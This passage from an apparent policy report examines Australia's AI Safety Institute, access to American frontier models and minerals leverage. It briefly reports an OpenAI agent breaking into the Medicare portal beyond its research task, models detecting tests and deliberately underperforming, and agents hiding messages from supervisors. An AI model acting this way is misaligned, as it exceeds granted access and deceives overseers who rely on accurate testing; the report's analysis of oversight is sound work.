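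Developers are more likely to object that an official might leak details of an unreleased model, or that testing will delay a launch while a competitor goes ahead. Australia can reduce both worries by vetting its testers and setting a time limit for their work. A power to stop a release would be much harder to obtain, and a company that could avoid that condition by training in the Gulf would probably do so.

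The US government might also issue an order, like the one in June, that forbids a developer to hand over a model after it has agreed to give Australia early access. The Australian government should therefore write into any hosting agreement what it receives if that happens, for example a larger share of the campus's chips.

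## What can a small AI safety institute contribute?

A government gains little from early access to a new model unless it employs people who can test it. In Australia, testing is the job of the Australian AI Safety Institute, a small body inside the industry department with a budget of about A$7.5 million a year. It advises ministers and regulators, but it cannot require a developer to hand over a model or fix one.

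### How it began and what it is for

Australia committed to creating an AI safety institute when it signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety in May 2024. By April 2025 it was the only signatory that had not met its commitments, according to The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025). The government announced the institute in November 2025, and the industry minister, Ayres, expected it to be running early in 2026. In May, ABC News (2026) reported that the institute's first confirmed staff member was its new head, Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist. It also put the institute's funding at A$29.9 million over four years.

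According to its *About us* page, the Australian AI Safety Institute aims to analyse and test new models and applications, help regulators and agencies respond to risks, and shape AI development and international governance in Australia's interests.

The second goal depends on other bodies' powers. If the institute found that a chatbot was encouraging teenagers to stop eating, the eSafety Commissioner would have to act against the company under online safety law. The institute could design the test, explain the results to the Commissioner's lawyers, and rerun the test once the company said it had fixed the fault.

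The budget would pay for 30 people at an illustrative A$250,000 each, including office costs, and leave nothing for computing.

### What it has done in 2026

Wells, Rishworth and four other ministers said in a joint statement in July, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, that the institute had started safety testing of frontier systems, begun alignment research with CSIRO (the national science agency) and finished a project on multi-agent risk. They did not name the models, describe the tests or give any results. The institute's first publication, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released on 10 August, covered only the multi-agent project, so at that point nobody outside government could judge whether the testing was any good.

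Little is public about the alignment research. Australian researchers have joined international exercises that tested models in different languages and checked agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber threats. Much of this expertise is outside government. Simpson-Young, who runs the Gradient Institute, an independent research body in Sydney, says the institute has worked on three of these exercises.

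Gradient also carried out the multi-agent project. Gradient's chief scientist, Tiberio Caetano, summed up the problem for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments into three tiers by who governs the agents.

The example of an insurer shows how the tiers differ. Under what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, the insurer's own agents process claims and pass work to one another, and the insurer can inspect or switch off every one of them. Under federated governance, its agent might buy car repairs in an online marketplace where each garage has its own agent. The garages' agents could agree on a higher price, and the insurer could do little except complain to the marketplace's operator. In an open environment,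 its agent deals with strangers on the internet, and the insurer may not know who runs the other agent or whether a person is involved at all.

The insurer therefore has less control at each tier and relies first on the marketplace's rules, then on public infrastructure, such as a standard way for agents to prove their identity. Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each risk and which risks nobody can act on. Ordinary supervision would not work against some of the failures they discuss, such as agents hiding messages to each other in innocent-looking text or acting too fast for human reviewers.

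The framework is built from existing research and talks with practitioners, without an experiment to measure how often these failures happen. Reid and colleagues deliberately make no policy recommendations. They also leave out failures that involve only one agent, which apparently include the Medicare break-in that OpenAI discovered a day after the framework was published. The framework can still help a company decide whether to let its agents trade with other people's. Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*, presented it to businesses for the National AI Centre, which turns the institute's findings into practical guidance.

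### What testers can conclude

In an evaluation, proving that a model can do something is much easier than proving that it can't. If a model writes a working program to break into a bank, the testers know it has that ability. If it fails, a more skilled user with better tools might have succeeded. How much the testers can learn from a failure depends largely on what the developer let them see.

| Access | What testers can learn | What they still can't tell |
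|---|---|---|
| The product customers use | How it handled the requests they tried | Whether a refusal came from the model or a separate filter |
| The same product before release | The same, but in time for the developer to fix faults | The same |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
| The model's written reasoning, and permission to retrain it | Signs that it recognised the test, and whether brief retraining brings out a dangerous ability | Whether the written reasoning reflects what drove its behaviour |
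| The weights | How it behaves on the testers' own machines, and some of what happens inside the network | What the developer's own agents have been doing |
| The developer's logs | What those agents did during training and testing | Anything the logs did not record |

Only access to the logs would have uncovered the Medicare break-in, because the agent was internal and customers could not use it. This is a good argument for the joint committee's proposal to place independent experts inside AI companies. Xinhua reported that OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet improperly. An independent expert could check whether that monitoring works. The institute could not afford to repeat OpenAI's search of its records, because its annual budget would cover only about ten days of the work.

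Testing for rare failures is also expensive. If an agent misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the agent misbehaves less than about 1 per cent of the time. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, they would need 300,000 clean runs. At an illustrative A$5 a run, this would cost A$1.5 million, a fifth of the institute's annual budget, to check one kind of misbehaviour in one model.

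The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use. Researchers have seen models detect that they were being tested and deliberately underperform, as Weatherall notes in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026). Repeating the same test won't solve that problem, but seeing the model's reasoning might help.

Answering some questions also requires secret knowledge. To find out whether a model could help somebody make a nerve agent, testers have to know which steps amateurs usually get wrong. A list of those steps is itself dangerous, so testers can't type it into a company's website. They need a copy of the model on a secure government machine, or an arrangement with company staff who hold security clearances.

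Even Britain's much larger AI Security Institute has no legal right to any of this access. Before Britain's 2024 election, according to Computer Weekly, a parliamentary committee was worried by reports that some developers had not let the institute test models before release, although they had agreed to do so at a summit in November 2023. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation still doesn't guarantee early access, or that anything will be done when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

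Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can test them without permission. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A dangerous cyber ability in a closed model may therefore be available to anyone, without company monitoring, about half a year later. Even if an institute gets access to the best closed models late, its results have some practical value, because hospitals and banks can use the time before open models catch up to fix their systems.

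### What other countries spend

Published budgets often mix annual figures with multi-year totals. Merchant gives annual figures for Britain, Canada and Australia, and Weatherall gives one for Singapore. The last column shows each annual figure divided by the country's rounded population.

| Country | Annual budget | In Australian dollars | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66 million | A$132 million | about A$1.90 |
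| Canada | C$10 million | A$11 million | about A$0.26 |
| Singapore | about A$11 million | A$11 million | about A$1.80 |
| Australia | A$7.5 million | A$7.5 million | about A$0.27 |

Australia spends about as much per person as Canada, but total spending matters more because testing a model costs the same whatever a country's population. Britain's total is nearly 18 times Australia's. Weatherall argues that all these budgets look insignificant beside the US$19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. That comparison somewhat overstates the problem, since checking a model costs far less than inventing it, but it does show how much money the institute is competing against when it tries to hire the same people.

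### What the professionals wanted

In late 2025, Good Ancestors, an Australian policy and research charity, asked 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy what attracted them to the institute, what would put them off working there and what its mission should be. According to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026), 67.9 per cent said strong international connections would help attract them or people like them. Ninety per cent called an overly bureaucratic culture a deal-breaker, and more than half said the same of a budget below A$10 million a year.

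When asked about the institute's mission, 58.2 per cent wanted it to cover both catastrophic risks and broader harms such as bias and loss of privacy, 30.6 per cent preferred a focus on catastrophic risks, and 11.2 per cent preferred the broader harms. None of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of the 139 respondents, so some evidently skipped the question.

Good Ancestors had an interest in the survey's results, having urged the Treasury to fund an institute in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025). It also surveyed people who might work at an institute or benefit from its grants and contacts, and who can be expected to favour a generous budget. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about what the public needs, but fairly good evidence about recruitment. They are discouraging for recruitment because the government set the budget below the level that more than half called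 a deal-breaker, and put the institute inside a government department. Some respondents would probably take the job anyway, since rejecting a job in a survey doesn't mean giving up a salary.

Majority support for covering everything is also weak evidence of how an institute should set its priorities, because most people would like it to do both jobs until they have to choose which one loses staff.

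### Three designs for A$7.5 million

Merchant would give the institute one job, testing models for threats to national security. Ten governments already belong to the international network of institutes, and private testing is growing too. British assurance firms, which check AI systems for clients, earned about £1 billion in 2024. Another general-purpose tester would therefore give Washington little it could not get elsewhere. But Australia is one of the few countries that can handle American secrets, through the Five Eyes alliance.

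Australia is also training people with relevant skills. The Australian Signals Directorate is spending A$9.9 billion over ten years on REDSPICE, a programme to expand its cyber capabilities, and Merchant considers the skills it builds close to those needed to test a model's hacking ability. Some of that work is below the top-secret level, which makes it easier for the institute to join in. Merchant suggests that Australia lead a group of Five Eyes countries in testing major open models for cyber risks, which could start without any developer's permission. The group would combine the results with intelligence about who might use the models.

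A security institute would have little time for scams, deepfakes or chatbots that harm teenagers. It would also publish less and have to hire from the small group of AI specialists who can get a clearance. Merchant's main purpose is to make Australia useful enough to the United States to win better access to models, and an institute with that purpose might hesitate to announce that a popular American model was unsafe. If the United States decided to do all its security testing itself, Australia would lose much of the expected benefit. The Strategist's case for a security-minded institute would still hold, because its aim was to make Australia less dependent on others for technical knowledge.

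A broad service to domestic regulators would do more for people whom AI is already harming. Conroy has said that the institute will deal with immediate harms, especially to vulnerable people, as well as frontier risks. A privacy or consumer regulator may see only a few difficult AI cases a year, so it makes sense for regulators to share one group of specialists. But their requests would quickly fill the staff's time, and the institute could lose the frontier knowledge that made its advice valuable. The legal scholar Fraser argues that the institute already has too little money for the range of work the government expects.

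The third option is to specialise in one neglected subject, such as multi-agent risk. Gradient had already studied it for the department in 2025, and *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025) identified six ways that interacting agents can fail. One respondent to the Good Ancestors survey instead proposed using Australia's experience with quarantine and agricultural diseases to test models for biological risks. A small country can contribute meaningfully to a subject like this, which would give other institutes a reason to share their own work in return. But a specialist in agent networks may have little to tell a minister who calls about a new hacking model. The institute may also build little expertise of its own if contractors do most of the research.

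Of these, the service to regulators is the hardest for another country to provide. British testers can find out whether a model helps people make nerve agents, and their findings will also apply in Australia. But they have no reason to check whether it gives correct advice about Australian welfare payments, or whether an AI agent can break into a state government's website. The institute could get most of its information on general dangers from abroad and spend its own testing money on questions like these. Merchant's open-model project could run alongside this work if the Signals Directorate supplied much of the staff and computing.

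This division of labour requires other countries to share what they find. Ayres and Charlton write in *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* that, under an agreement with Britain, the two countries' institutes exchange expertise on AI capabilities and testing methods and conduct joint research. The ministers don't mention a right to see British results on a particular unreleased model, which the developer may have supplied in confidence. Australia therefore needs enough skill to repeat an important test when it can't see the original and to notice when a foreign result looks wrong, which justifies paying for a little duplication.

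### Independence and a legal footing

The institute belongs to a department that also wants businesses to adopt and invest in AI. It has no statute of its own, so a minister could redirect or close it without asking parliament to repeal anything. This is a realistic worry. Fraser recounts that the government spent 15 months and A$200,000 setting up an expert AI advisory body, then scrapped it in February 2026 with little explanation.

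Fraser wants the institute to have more money, greater independence, stronger powers and a clearer relationship with the new Office of AI. Being inside a department need not prevent it from succeeding, since Britain's institute is also part of one and has an international reputation. But Britain's institute has far more money, and it built much of that reputation by publishing its findings. Australia's could start by publishing its methods and results, with dangerous details removed, which would need no new law and would also help public confidence. The philanthropic foundation Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) found that only 9 per cent of 2,010 Australians polled in January had heard of the institute or the National AI Plan. The institute had barely begun by then, so the figure is only a baseline.

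The institute also collaborates with frontier developers under voluntary agreements. A company that dislikes a critical finding could be slower to share its next model, which puts pressure on the testers. A statute could reduce that pressure by giving them a right to access, a duty to publish and a director whom the minister could not easily dismiss. Developers might then become more guarded and send lawyers to meetings instead of engineers. Keeping enforcement in a separate regulator, as the government announced in November, should help, provided the law specifies which findings the testers must pass on.

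The same announcement would require frontier developers to have their models independently evaluated. If five companies each released three important models a year, the institute could spend only A$500,000 on each model, even if it did nothing else. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the duty as third-party evaluation, which might allow private testers to do some of the work at the developers' expense. The institute would then need to check the testers, because a firm that depends on OpenAI for its fees has a reason to be lenient with OpenAI.

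## How can Australia secure access to models it does not control?

Anyone who tests or uses a frontier model in Australia relies on a foreign company to keep supplying it. The federal government can bargain for better terms and prepare for a cut-off. So far it has signed agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft, but these don't guarantee access to any particular model. In August 2026 it was still negotiating a technology deal with the United States.

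Losing access is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. A model that finds weaknesses in software is as useful to attackers as to defenders. If criminals can use such a model before an Australian hospital can, the hospital has to look for its own weaknesses with worse tools than its attackers have.

### Who gets the strongest model first

Australian organisations were not in the first group to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Merchant reports that they gained access only when Anthropic later expanded the programme, Project Glasswing. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to users it had vetted. Merchant concludes that Australia can no longer count on getting the most capable models as soon as Americans do.

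The wait for access to Mythos Preview probably harmed Australia less than it first appears. If an American software company used the model to repair its own product, its Australian customers got the repair too. The wait mattered more for software that only Australians run, such as the Medicare statistics portal, because no American company was going to check it.

The Australian government has also told its agencies that they can defend themselves without the best models. In a mandatory 2026 advisory, described in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the Department of Home Affairs tells them to install updates and close off old systems first, because AI has cut the time between when a weakness is discovered and when it is used in an attack from days to hours. This is good advice for agencies that are behind on their updates, as auditors have found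 some to be. It helps less against weaknesses nobody has found yet, because there is no update to install.

### The June suspension

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Blocking users in countries such as Australia would therefore not have been enough. A company that doesn't verify its customers' nationality has no quick way to comply with such an order, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

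The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards, that involved asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known weaknesses, and said other public models could find them too. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so under a fair and transparent law. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the fault, but its account can't be checked against the letter.

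Some of the people the restriction was supposed to protect lost access too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among cybersecurity firms, just as Anthropic was hoping to offer the technology to more businesses.

The US Commerce Department allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 a few days before lifting the controls entirely, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reports that by then the company had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the US government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable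 had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

The suspension lasted less than three weeks, but this is only mildly reassuring because American customers had also lost access, which gave Washington domestic reasons to settle quickly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers build such controls, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and few Americans would notice.

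While the models were still off, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Australia is not in the G7, so it would have to negotiate its own entry to the scheme.

### Managed dependence

Merchant's strategy is called managed dependence. Merchant argues that Australia will rely on American AI whatever it does, so it should negotiate the terms before anything goes wrong. Merchant wants Australia to have unrestricted access to the most capable models, on a par with what Americans can use at home. American companies should also reliably provide enough computing capacity inside Australia to run models for sensitive work, such as intelligence analysis.

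The negotiations would take place at three layers, because a different party can interrupt the service at each.

| Other party | What Merchant would ask for | Where Australia stands |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Exemption from export controls on frontier models, in a deal that does not depend on other disputes | Agreed in October 2025 to develop a technology deal, unfinished in August 2026 |
| Frontier developers | New models as early as Americans get them, copies for classified systems, fair prices for Australian customers | Non-binding memorandum with Anthropic, April 2026 |
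| Cloud providers | Commitments on capacity, continuity and price for sensitive work | Non-binding memorandum with Microsoft, April 2026, without those commitments |

Of these items, an export exemption would have mattered most in June. Merchant finds a precedent in AUKUS, the defence pact with Britain and the United States. Under the pact, Washington certified Australia's export controls, which allowed much defence trade without licences. The same approach could cover AI models. But officials imposed the June order without warning, and it applied to every foreign national, with no exception for close allies. An exemption would need to hold in that kind of emergency, when governments are least willing to be bound by one.

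Merchant's first condition also goes further than safety requires. A staged release works by keeping a dangerous model in few hands while defenders repair their systems. If every ally got unrestricted access on the first day, the release would barely be staged. Australia would have a better case for a few places in the first group, for the Australian Signals Directorate and companies that run hospitals, banks and power grids.

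Merchant expects the agreements to protect Australia partly by making it embarrassing and expensive for the United States to cut off access, once its government has publicly called Australia a trusted AI partner and its companies have spent billions on data centres there. This would deter an official who wanted to use access as a bargaining chip, but it would do less to stop one who sincerely believed that a model was dangerous.

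### What Australia has signed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a memorandum with the industry minister, Tim Ayres, on 1 April 2026, the first such agreement under the National AI Plan. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), the two sides agree to exchange technical knowledge with the AI Safety Institute, study AI's effects on the economy and forecast what infrastructure frontier AI will need. Anthropic also agrees to follow the government's expectations for data centres. The closest the memorandum comes to promising access is a statement that the company "intends to take steps" to benefit local industry and researchers through access to its infrastructure. It does not mention new models, continuity of access or notice of a suspension, and it has no legal effect.

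Anthropic described the agreement more generously in its announcement, promising to share findings about new capabilities and take part in joint safety evaluations. It also announced A$3 million in partnerships with Australian research institutions. These commitments would help the institute's testers, but a joint evaluation would not help a hospital that wants to run the model.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), a briefing for ministers before the signing that the department later released, helps explain the omissions. Under "what we want", it lists Anthropic's investment and operations in Australia first, followed by recognising the memorandum and managing AI's effects on the economy and society. Secure access to models is not on the list. The government could still ask for it, because officials expected the memorandum to work like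 a "head agreement", possibly followed by detailed deals on subjects such as safety. The June suspension, ten weeks after the signing, gave the government a good reason to ask.

The agreement with Microsoft followed on 23 April. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft commits to meeting the data centre expectations and says it intends to keep expanding its computing capacity in Australia. It will also work with the AI Safety Institute on subjects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Alongside the memorandum, Microsoft announced an investment of A$25 billion and plans to expand its Australian footprint by more than 140 per cent by the end of 2029. Neither the investment nor the memorandum reserves any of that capacity for Australian agencies if chips run short.

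Such terms may belong in contracts rather than memoranda. The public service buys Microsoft's products under a separate purchasing arrangement, and a contract can include enforceable terms on notice periods, reserved capacity and compensation. Britain has memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which Merchant considers stronger because each commits the company to deploying AI in government. Even these only partly cover secure systems and do not help private customers.

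The United States and Australia agreed to develop a Technology Prosperity Deal when Albanese visited the White House in October 2025 (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). It is meant to cover joint work and investment in AI, quantum computing and other technologies. Washington has signed similar deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea, based on much the same template. The British deal depended on progress in unrelated trade talks, which let the United States suspend it as a punishment. Australia could be exposed to similar pressure because it also has a trade dispute with the United States. In August 2026, Albanese was still asking Trump to exempt Australia from all tariffs (Jose, *Australia’s Albanese says AUKUS remains ‘full steam ahead’ after Trump call*, 2026). Since its close alliance with the United States has not won it that exemption, Australia should not assume that the alliance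 alone will secure access to AI models.

### What gallium can buy

Merchant therefore looks for something the United States needs. Like land and power, it has to be critical, hard to substitute and scarce. Hosting the training of American models or testing models for national security might qualify. But critical minerals brought Australia into negotiations in 2025, and gallium shows how much leverage they could provide.

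Gallium is a metal that companies can recover while refining bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. China produces about 98 per cent of it and banned exports to the United States in December 2024. Manufacturers use gallium in some semiconductors, including chips that control electric power and lasers that carry data between machines. The processors that do most of AI's arithmetic are made mainly of silicon, so a shortage would hurt data centres without stopping chip production. Gallium is important enough to pass the first test, though less clearly than a material that every processor needed.

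Merchant finds no engineering workaround that could replace critical minerals at scale in the near term, but a buyer can prepare for a shortage by stockpiling. A hundred tonnes of gallium takes up only about 17 cubic metres, so the United States could store several years' worth in a modest warehouse. It would still need a supplier, but the stockpile would give it time to find a new one.

Australia's expected share of gallium supply depends on whether Chinese production is counted. The American aluminium company Alcoa plans to recover gallium at its Wagerup refinery in Western Australia. Capital Brief puts the project's expected output at about 10 per cent of world supply. Merchant counts only gallium mined and refined outside China, because that is what Washington wants, and projects that Wagerup will provide 32 per cent of it by 2028–29. A second plant at Alcoa's Pinjarra refinery would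 raise Australia's share to 55 per cent.

These percentages imply a very small market. If Wagerup's full capacity of 100 tonnes a year is 32 per cent of the total outside China, that total is only about 310 tonnes, and Pinjarra would have to add about 160 tonnes. The table uses these figures to show how easily the share could change, though its last row is hypothetical.

| Case | Australian output (tonnes a year) | Total outside China | Australian share |
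|---|---|---|---|
| Wagerup reaches only its first-phase target | 60 | 270 | 22% |
| Wagerup at full capacity | 100 | 310 | 32% |
| Wagerup and Pinjarra | 260 | 470 | 55% |
| Both, and other countries add 200 tonnes | 260 | 670 | 39% |

Merchant regards 32 per cent as too little for leverage and 55 per cent as enough, and so recommends that ministers prioritise approving the Huntly mine, which would supply Pinjarra with bauxite for decades. Some voters may find it hard to accept that environment ministers would be deciding on a mine partly to secure access to AI models. China could also flood the market and push the price below what an Australian plant needs to survive. The government plans to guard against this with a guaranteed minimum price, so taxpayers would bear some of the cost of the leverage.

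Australia's position is stronger in neodymium and praseodymium, two rare earths used in magnets. Merchant projects that Australian-owned or Australian-sourced production will make up about 68 per cent of supply outside China in 2030, compared with about 14 per cent for lithium. All these projections assume that companies build every announced plant on time and run it at full capacity.

Even a dominant share of supply might give Australia little leverage, because it has already agreed to provide the minerals. Thomson Geer's *US* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the two governments had announced about US$3.6 billion in finance for 11 deals under the October 2025 framework, including US$2.2 billion from the United States. The US Department of War is to fund construction of a 100-tonne gallium refinery in Western Australia, according to The Dallas Express. The United States has not promised access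 to any models in return for the gallium, and the technology deal announced at the same meeting as the framework was still unfinished months later.

Merchant would reply that Australia gains from being indispensable and has no need to threaten anyone. Merchant uses this "cooperative leverage" to explain AUKUS, in which Australia obtained American submarine technology because it was useful and trusted. On this view, threatening to withhold minerals would destroy the trust that makes Australia valuable. This describes the alliance fairly, but if Australia rules out withholding anything, it must rely on its customers' goodwill to get anything in return. It can still decide which new projects to subsidise and how fast to approve them. It would do best to settle access terms before committing public money to Pinjarra.

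### The case for building at home

The rival strategy is to own more of the technology. Merchant describes a proposal for government-owned "AI factories" that would develop Australian AI at a cost of A$4.5–5 billion over five years. *Stop Sleepwalking*, a Social Cyber Institute essay by Greg Austin and Glenn Withers, argues for a public "sovereign AI cloud". Austin and Withers point out that a few global companies hold most of the computing power, while smaller agencies and businesses face high costs, long waits and doubts about the security of their data. A public cloud could give these smaller users affordable computing for work such as medical research, on condition that they protect people's rights and show real benefits. It would include secure "data labs" where, for example, border, police and welfare records could be combined under strict rules to detect organised fraud.

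Merchant objects that A$5 billion would buy a model well behind the frontier. Importing American models is cheaper while Australia has access to them, and a weaker model can't replace them if it loses access. Even if Australia owned the data centres, it would still depend on the US for chips.

The first objection is right about competing at the frontier. At an illustrative A$75,000 for each installed chip, half of A$5 billion would buy about 33,000 chips. If each performed a thousand trillion operations a second at full utilisation, together they could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks, enough to meet California's definition of a frontier model. But Merchant cites an estimate that the compute needed for frontier training doubles about every six months, which would be roughly a thousandfold increase over the proposal's five years. Better chips would offset some of that increase,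 but far from all of it.

For ordinary public services, however, Merchant dismisses the weaker model too quickly. A tax office that loses access to its usual model could still sort letters with a less capable one. By the British institute's measurements, leading open models are only months behind closed ones in cyber abilities, so a government could download a useful model without training its own.

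Dependence on American cloud services is also more urgent than dependence on American chips. An American cloud company can switch off a service overnight. If the United States stopped selling chips, the ones already in Canberra would keep working for several years, which is long enough to negotiate or find another supplier. A modest public cloud would also improve Australia's bargaining position, because the country could get by without a deal. Merchant accepts that sensitive work needs secure computing inside Australia, but is content for American companies to run most of it.

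Minderoo Foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcome Report* recommends a middle course in which Australia builds its own capability where control matters most and relies less on hyperscalers. Keeping the list of those areas short is hard. If Australia spent most of A$5 billion on a national chatbot, it would have little left for the machines that keep welfare payments running.

### A second supplier or a downloaded model

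A cheaper precaution is to avoid depending on one product. Using several American suppliers would protect an agency if one of them raised its prices, failed or left Australia. It would offer less protection against US government restrictions, which can affect several suppliers at once. Around the time of the Anthropic suspension, OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

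An agency could instead arrange for a developer to install a closed model on the agency's own secure machines. The model would keep running if the connection to the United States failed, but it would fall behind without updates. An agency wouldn't need permission to use open-weight models, but it would rely on developers continuing to publish good ones. Merchant doubts that they always will, since companies and governments may prefer to keep their strongest systems to themselves.

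| Disruption | Second American supplier | Closed model on Australian machines | Open-weight model on Australian machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer withdraws its service | Works | Works until the contract ends, without updates | Works |
| Washington restricts one developer's models | Works, unless officials restrict the second supplier too | Probably runs, but using it might break American law | Works |
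| Washington restricts all frontier models | Fails for the best models | As above | Works, with a weaker model |
| The United States stops exporting chips | Depends on chips already in Australia | Works until the machines wear out | Works until the machines wear out |

Open models do best in the table because the table leaves out quality and origin. Some of the strongest open models come from China, and Merchant rules out Chinese AI for the most sensitive security and economic uses. An agency can run a downloaded model on an isolated machine, since the model does not need to send anything back to its maker. The model might still contain hidden faults, such as a tendency to write insecure code in certain circumstances. An agency would have to test it before relying on it, and should begin testing before an emergency.

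### Does asking for access weaken regulation?

A government that wants favours from AI companies may hesitate to regulate them, even without a corrupt bargain. Ministers might drop a clause from a bill because a signing ceremony with a company was coming up, and nobody outside the discussions would know.

Investors and Washington can both pressure Australia. Google reportedly paused a A$20 billion data centre plan over tax concerns, according to Business News Australia's *Microsoft pledges a $25b investment on Australian data centre and AI buildout*. In December 2025, Australia joined the United States and five other countries in signing the Pax Silica Declaration, an agreement on secure technology supply chains. In June 2026, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration under the same initiative that favoured pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's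 *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Washington could easily ask for similar language in a technology deal.

So far, though, Australia has become more willing to regulate while seeking access. Both memoranda rule out preferential treatment in regulatory decisions, and Albanese announced mandatory standards less than three months after signing the second. At the United Nations in September, Trump rejected calls for more protections and Albanese argued for greater human control over AI. They then had a warm conversation at dinner and took a selfie (The New Daily, *Albanese meets Trump after President rejects AI call*, 2026). In November, Australia signed another American-led declaration on AI supply chains, and Albanese promoted his planned AI law to South-East Asian leaders at almost the same time (The Queenslander, *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks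 to US and China*, 2026).

This is decent evidence that a public disagreement over AI does not wreck the alliance, but weaker evidence about what will be in the law, since there is no bill yet and the announcement alone places no burden on the companies. *The Australian Defence Minister's AI Bonanza Is All About US Sovereignty*, an opinion piece from Sydney Criminal Lawyers, reports that assistant minister Andrew Charlton said Silicon Valley operators welcomed the Australian standards. They may have done so because the standards are sensible or because they expect them to be mild.

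The pressure would also grow if Merchant's strategy succeeded. Australia had little to lose by offending Anthropic in July because Anthropic had promised it so little. A government with guaranteed early access to every new model would have more to lose, because the other side could withdraw that access, just as Washington suspended its technology deal with Britain.

Merchant's proposal to put access terms into the Australian Standards for AI adds a further difficulty, because the same officials would negotiate over both safety rules and cheap computing for government, and could give up some of one to get more of the other. Separate laws or contracts would make this trade harder. Passing the safety law before signing the technology deal would also help, because negotiators can't easily offer to drop a duty that parliament has already imposed.

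## How can Australia limit harm that it cannot prevent?

The main attraction of resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm that nobody prevented, is that Australia can build it without foreign cooperation. Hospitals can replace old servers and banks can rehearse outages even if the US government refuses an access deal, or a developer ignores a rule or leaves the market. Resilience also works whatever the source of the harm. A well-maintained website resists an American company's stray AI agent, a criminal gang and a teenager with a downloaded AI model equally well.

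A downloaded model is the hardest of these to control by law, because nobody can recall it. *Horizon 2* (2025), Good Ancestors' submission to the Department of Home Affairs, cites research finding that removing the safeguards from open-weight models raised their compliance with dangerous requests from less than about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent.

### What 64 experts thought of the existing rules

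In 2025, Good Ancestors surveyed 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security or law for its AI Legislation Stress Test, to find out whether Australia's laws and regulators could cope with general-purpose AI. For each of five threats, they judged whether current government measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be. Moderate harm started at 9 deaths or A$20 million in damage, and "significant" harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million.

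| Threat | Measures inadequate | Moderate harm likely | At least significant harm if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents, which fail at a task and may hide it | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agents, which do things nobody asked for | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | 84% | 33% | 77% |
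| Loss of control over an AI system | 93% | 18% | 74% |

Good Ancestors campaigns for an Australian AI act, and people who agree to fill in a survey like this probably worry about AI more than their colleagues do. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what experts in general believe. The likelihood figures also sound more alarming than they are, because one bad computer failure could cost A$20 million. The survey is from August 2025, before the government had set up the AI Safety Institute or announced mandatory standards.

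The threats were well chosen. Good Ancestors' example of unauthorised action was an AI agent that breaks into confidential databases when asked for market research. Ten months later, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the Medicare statistics portal.

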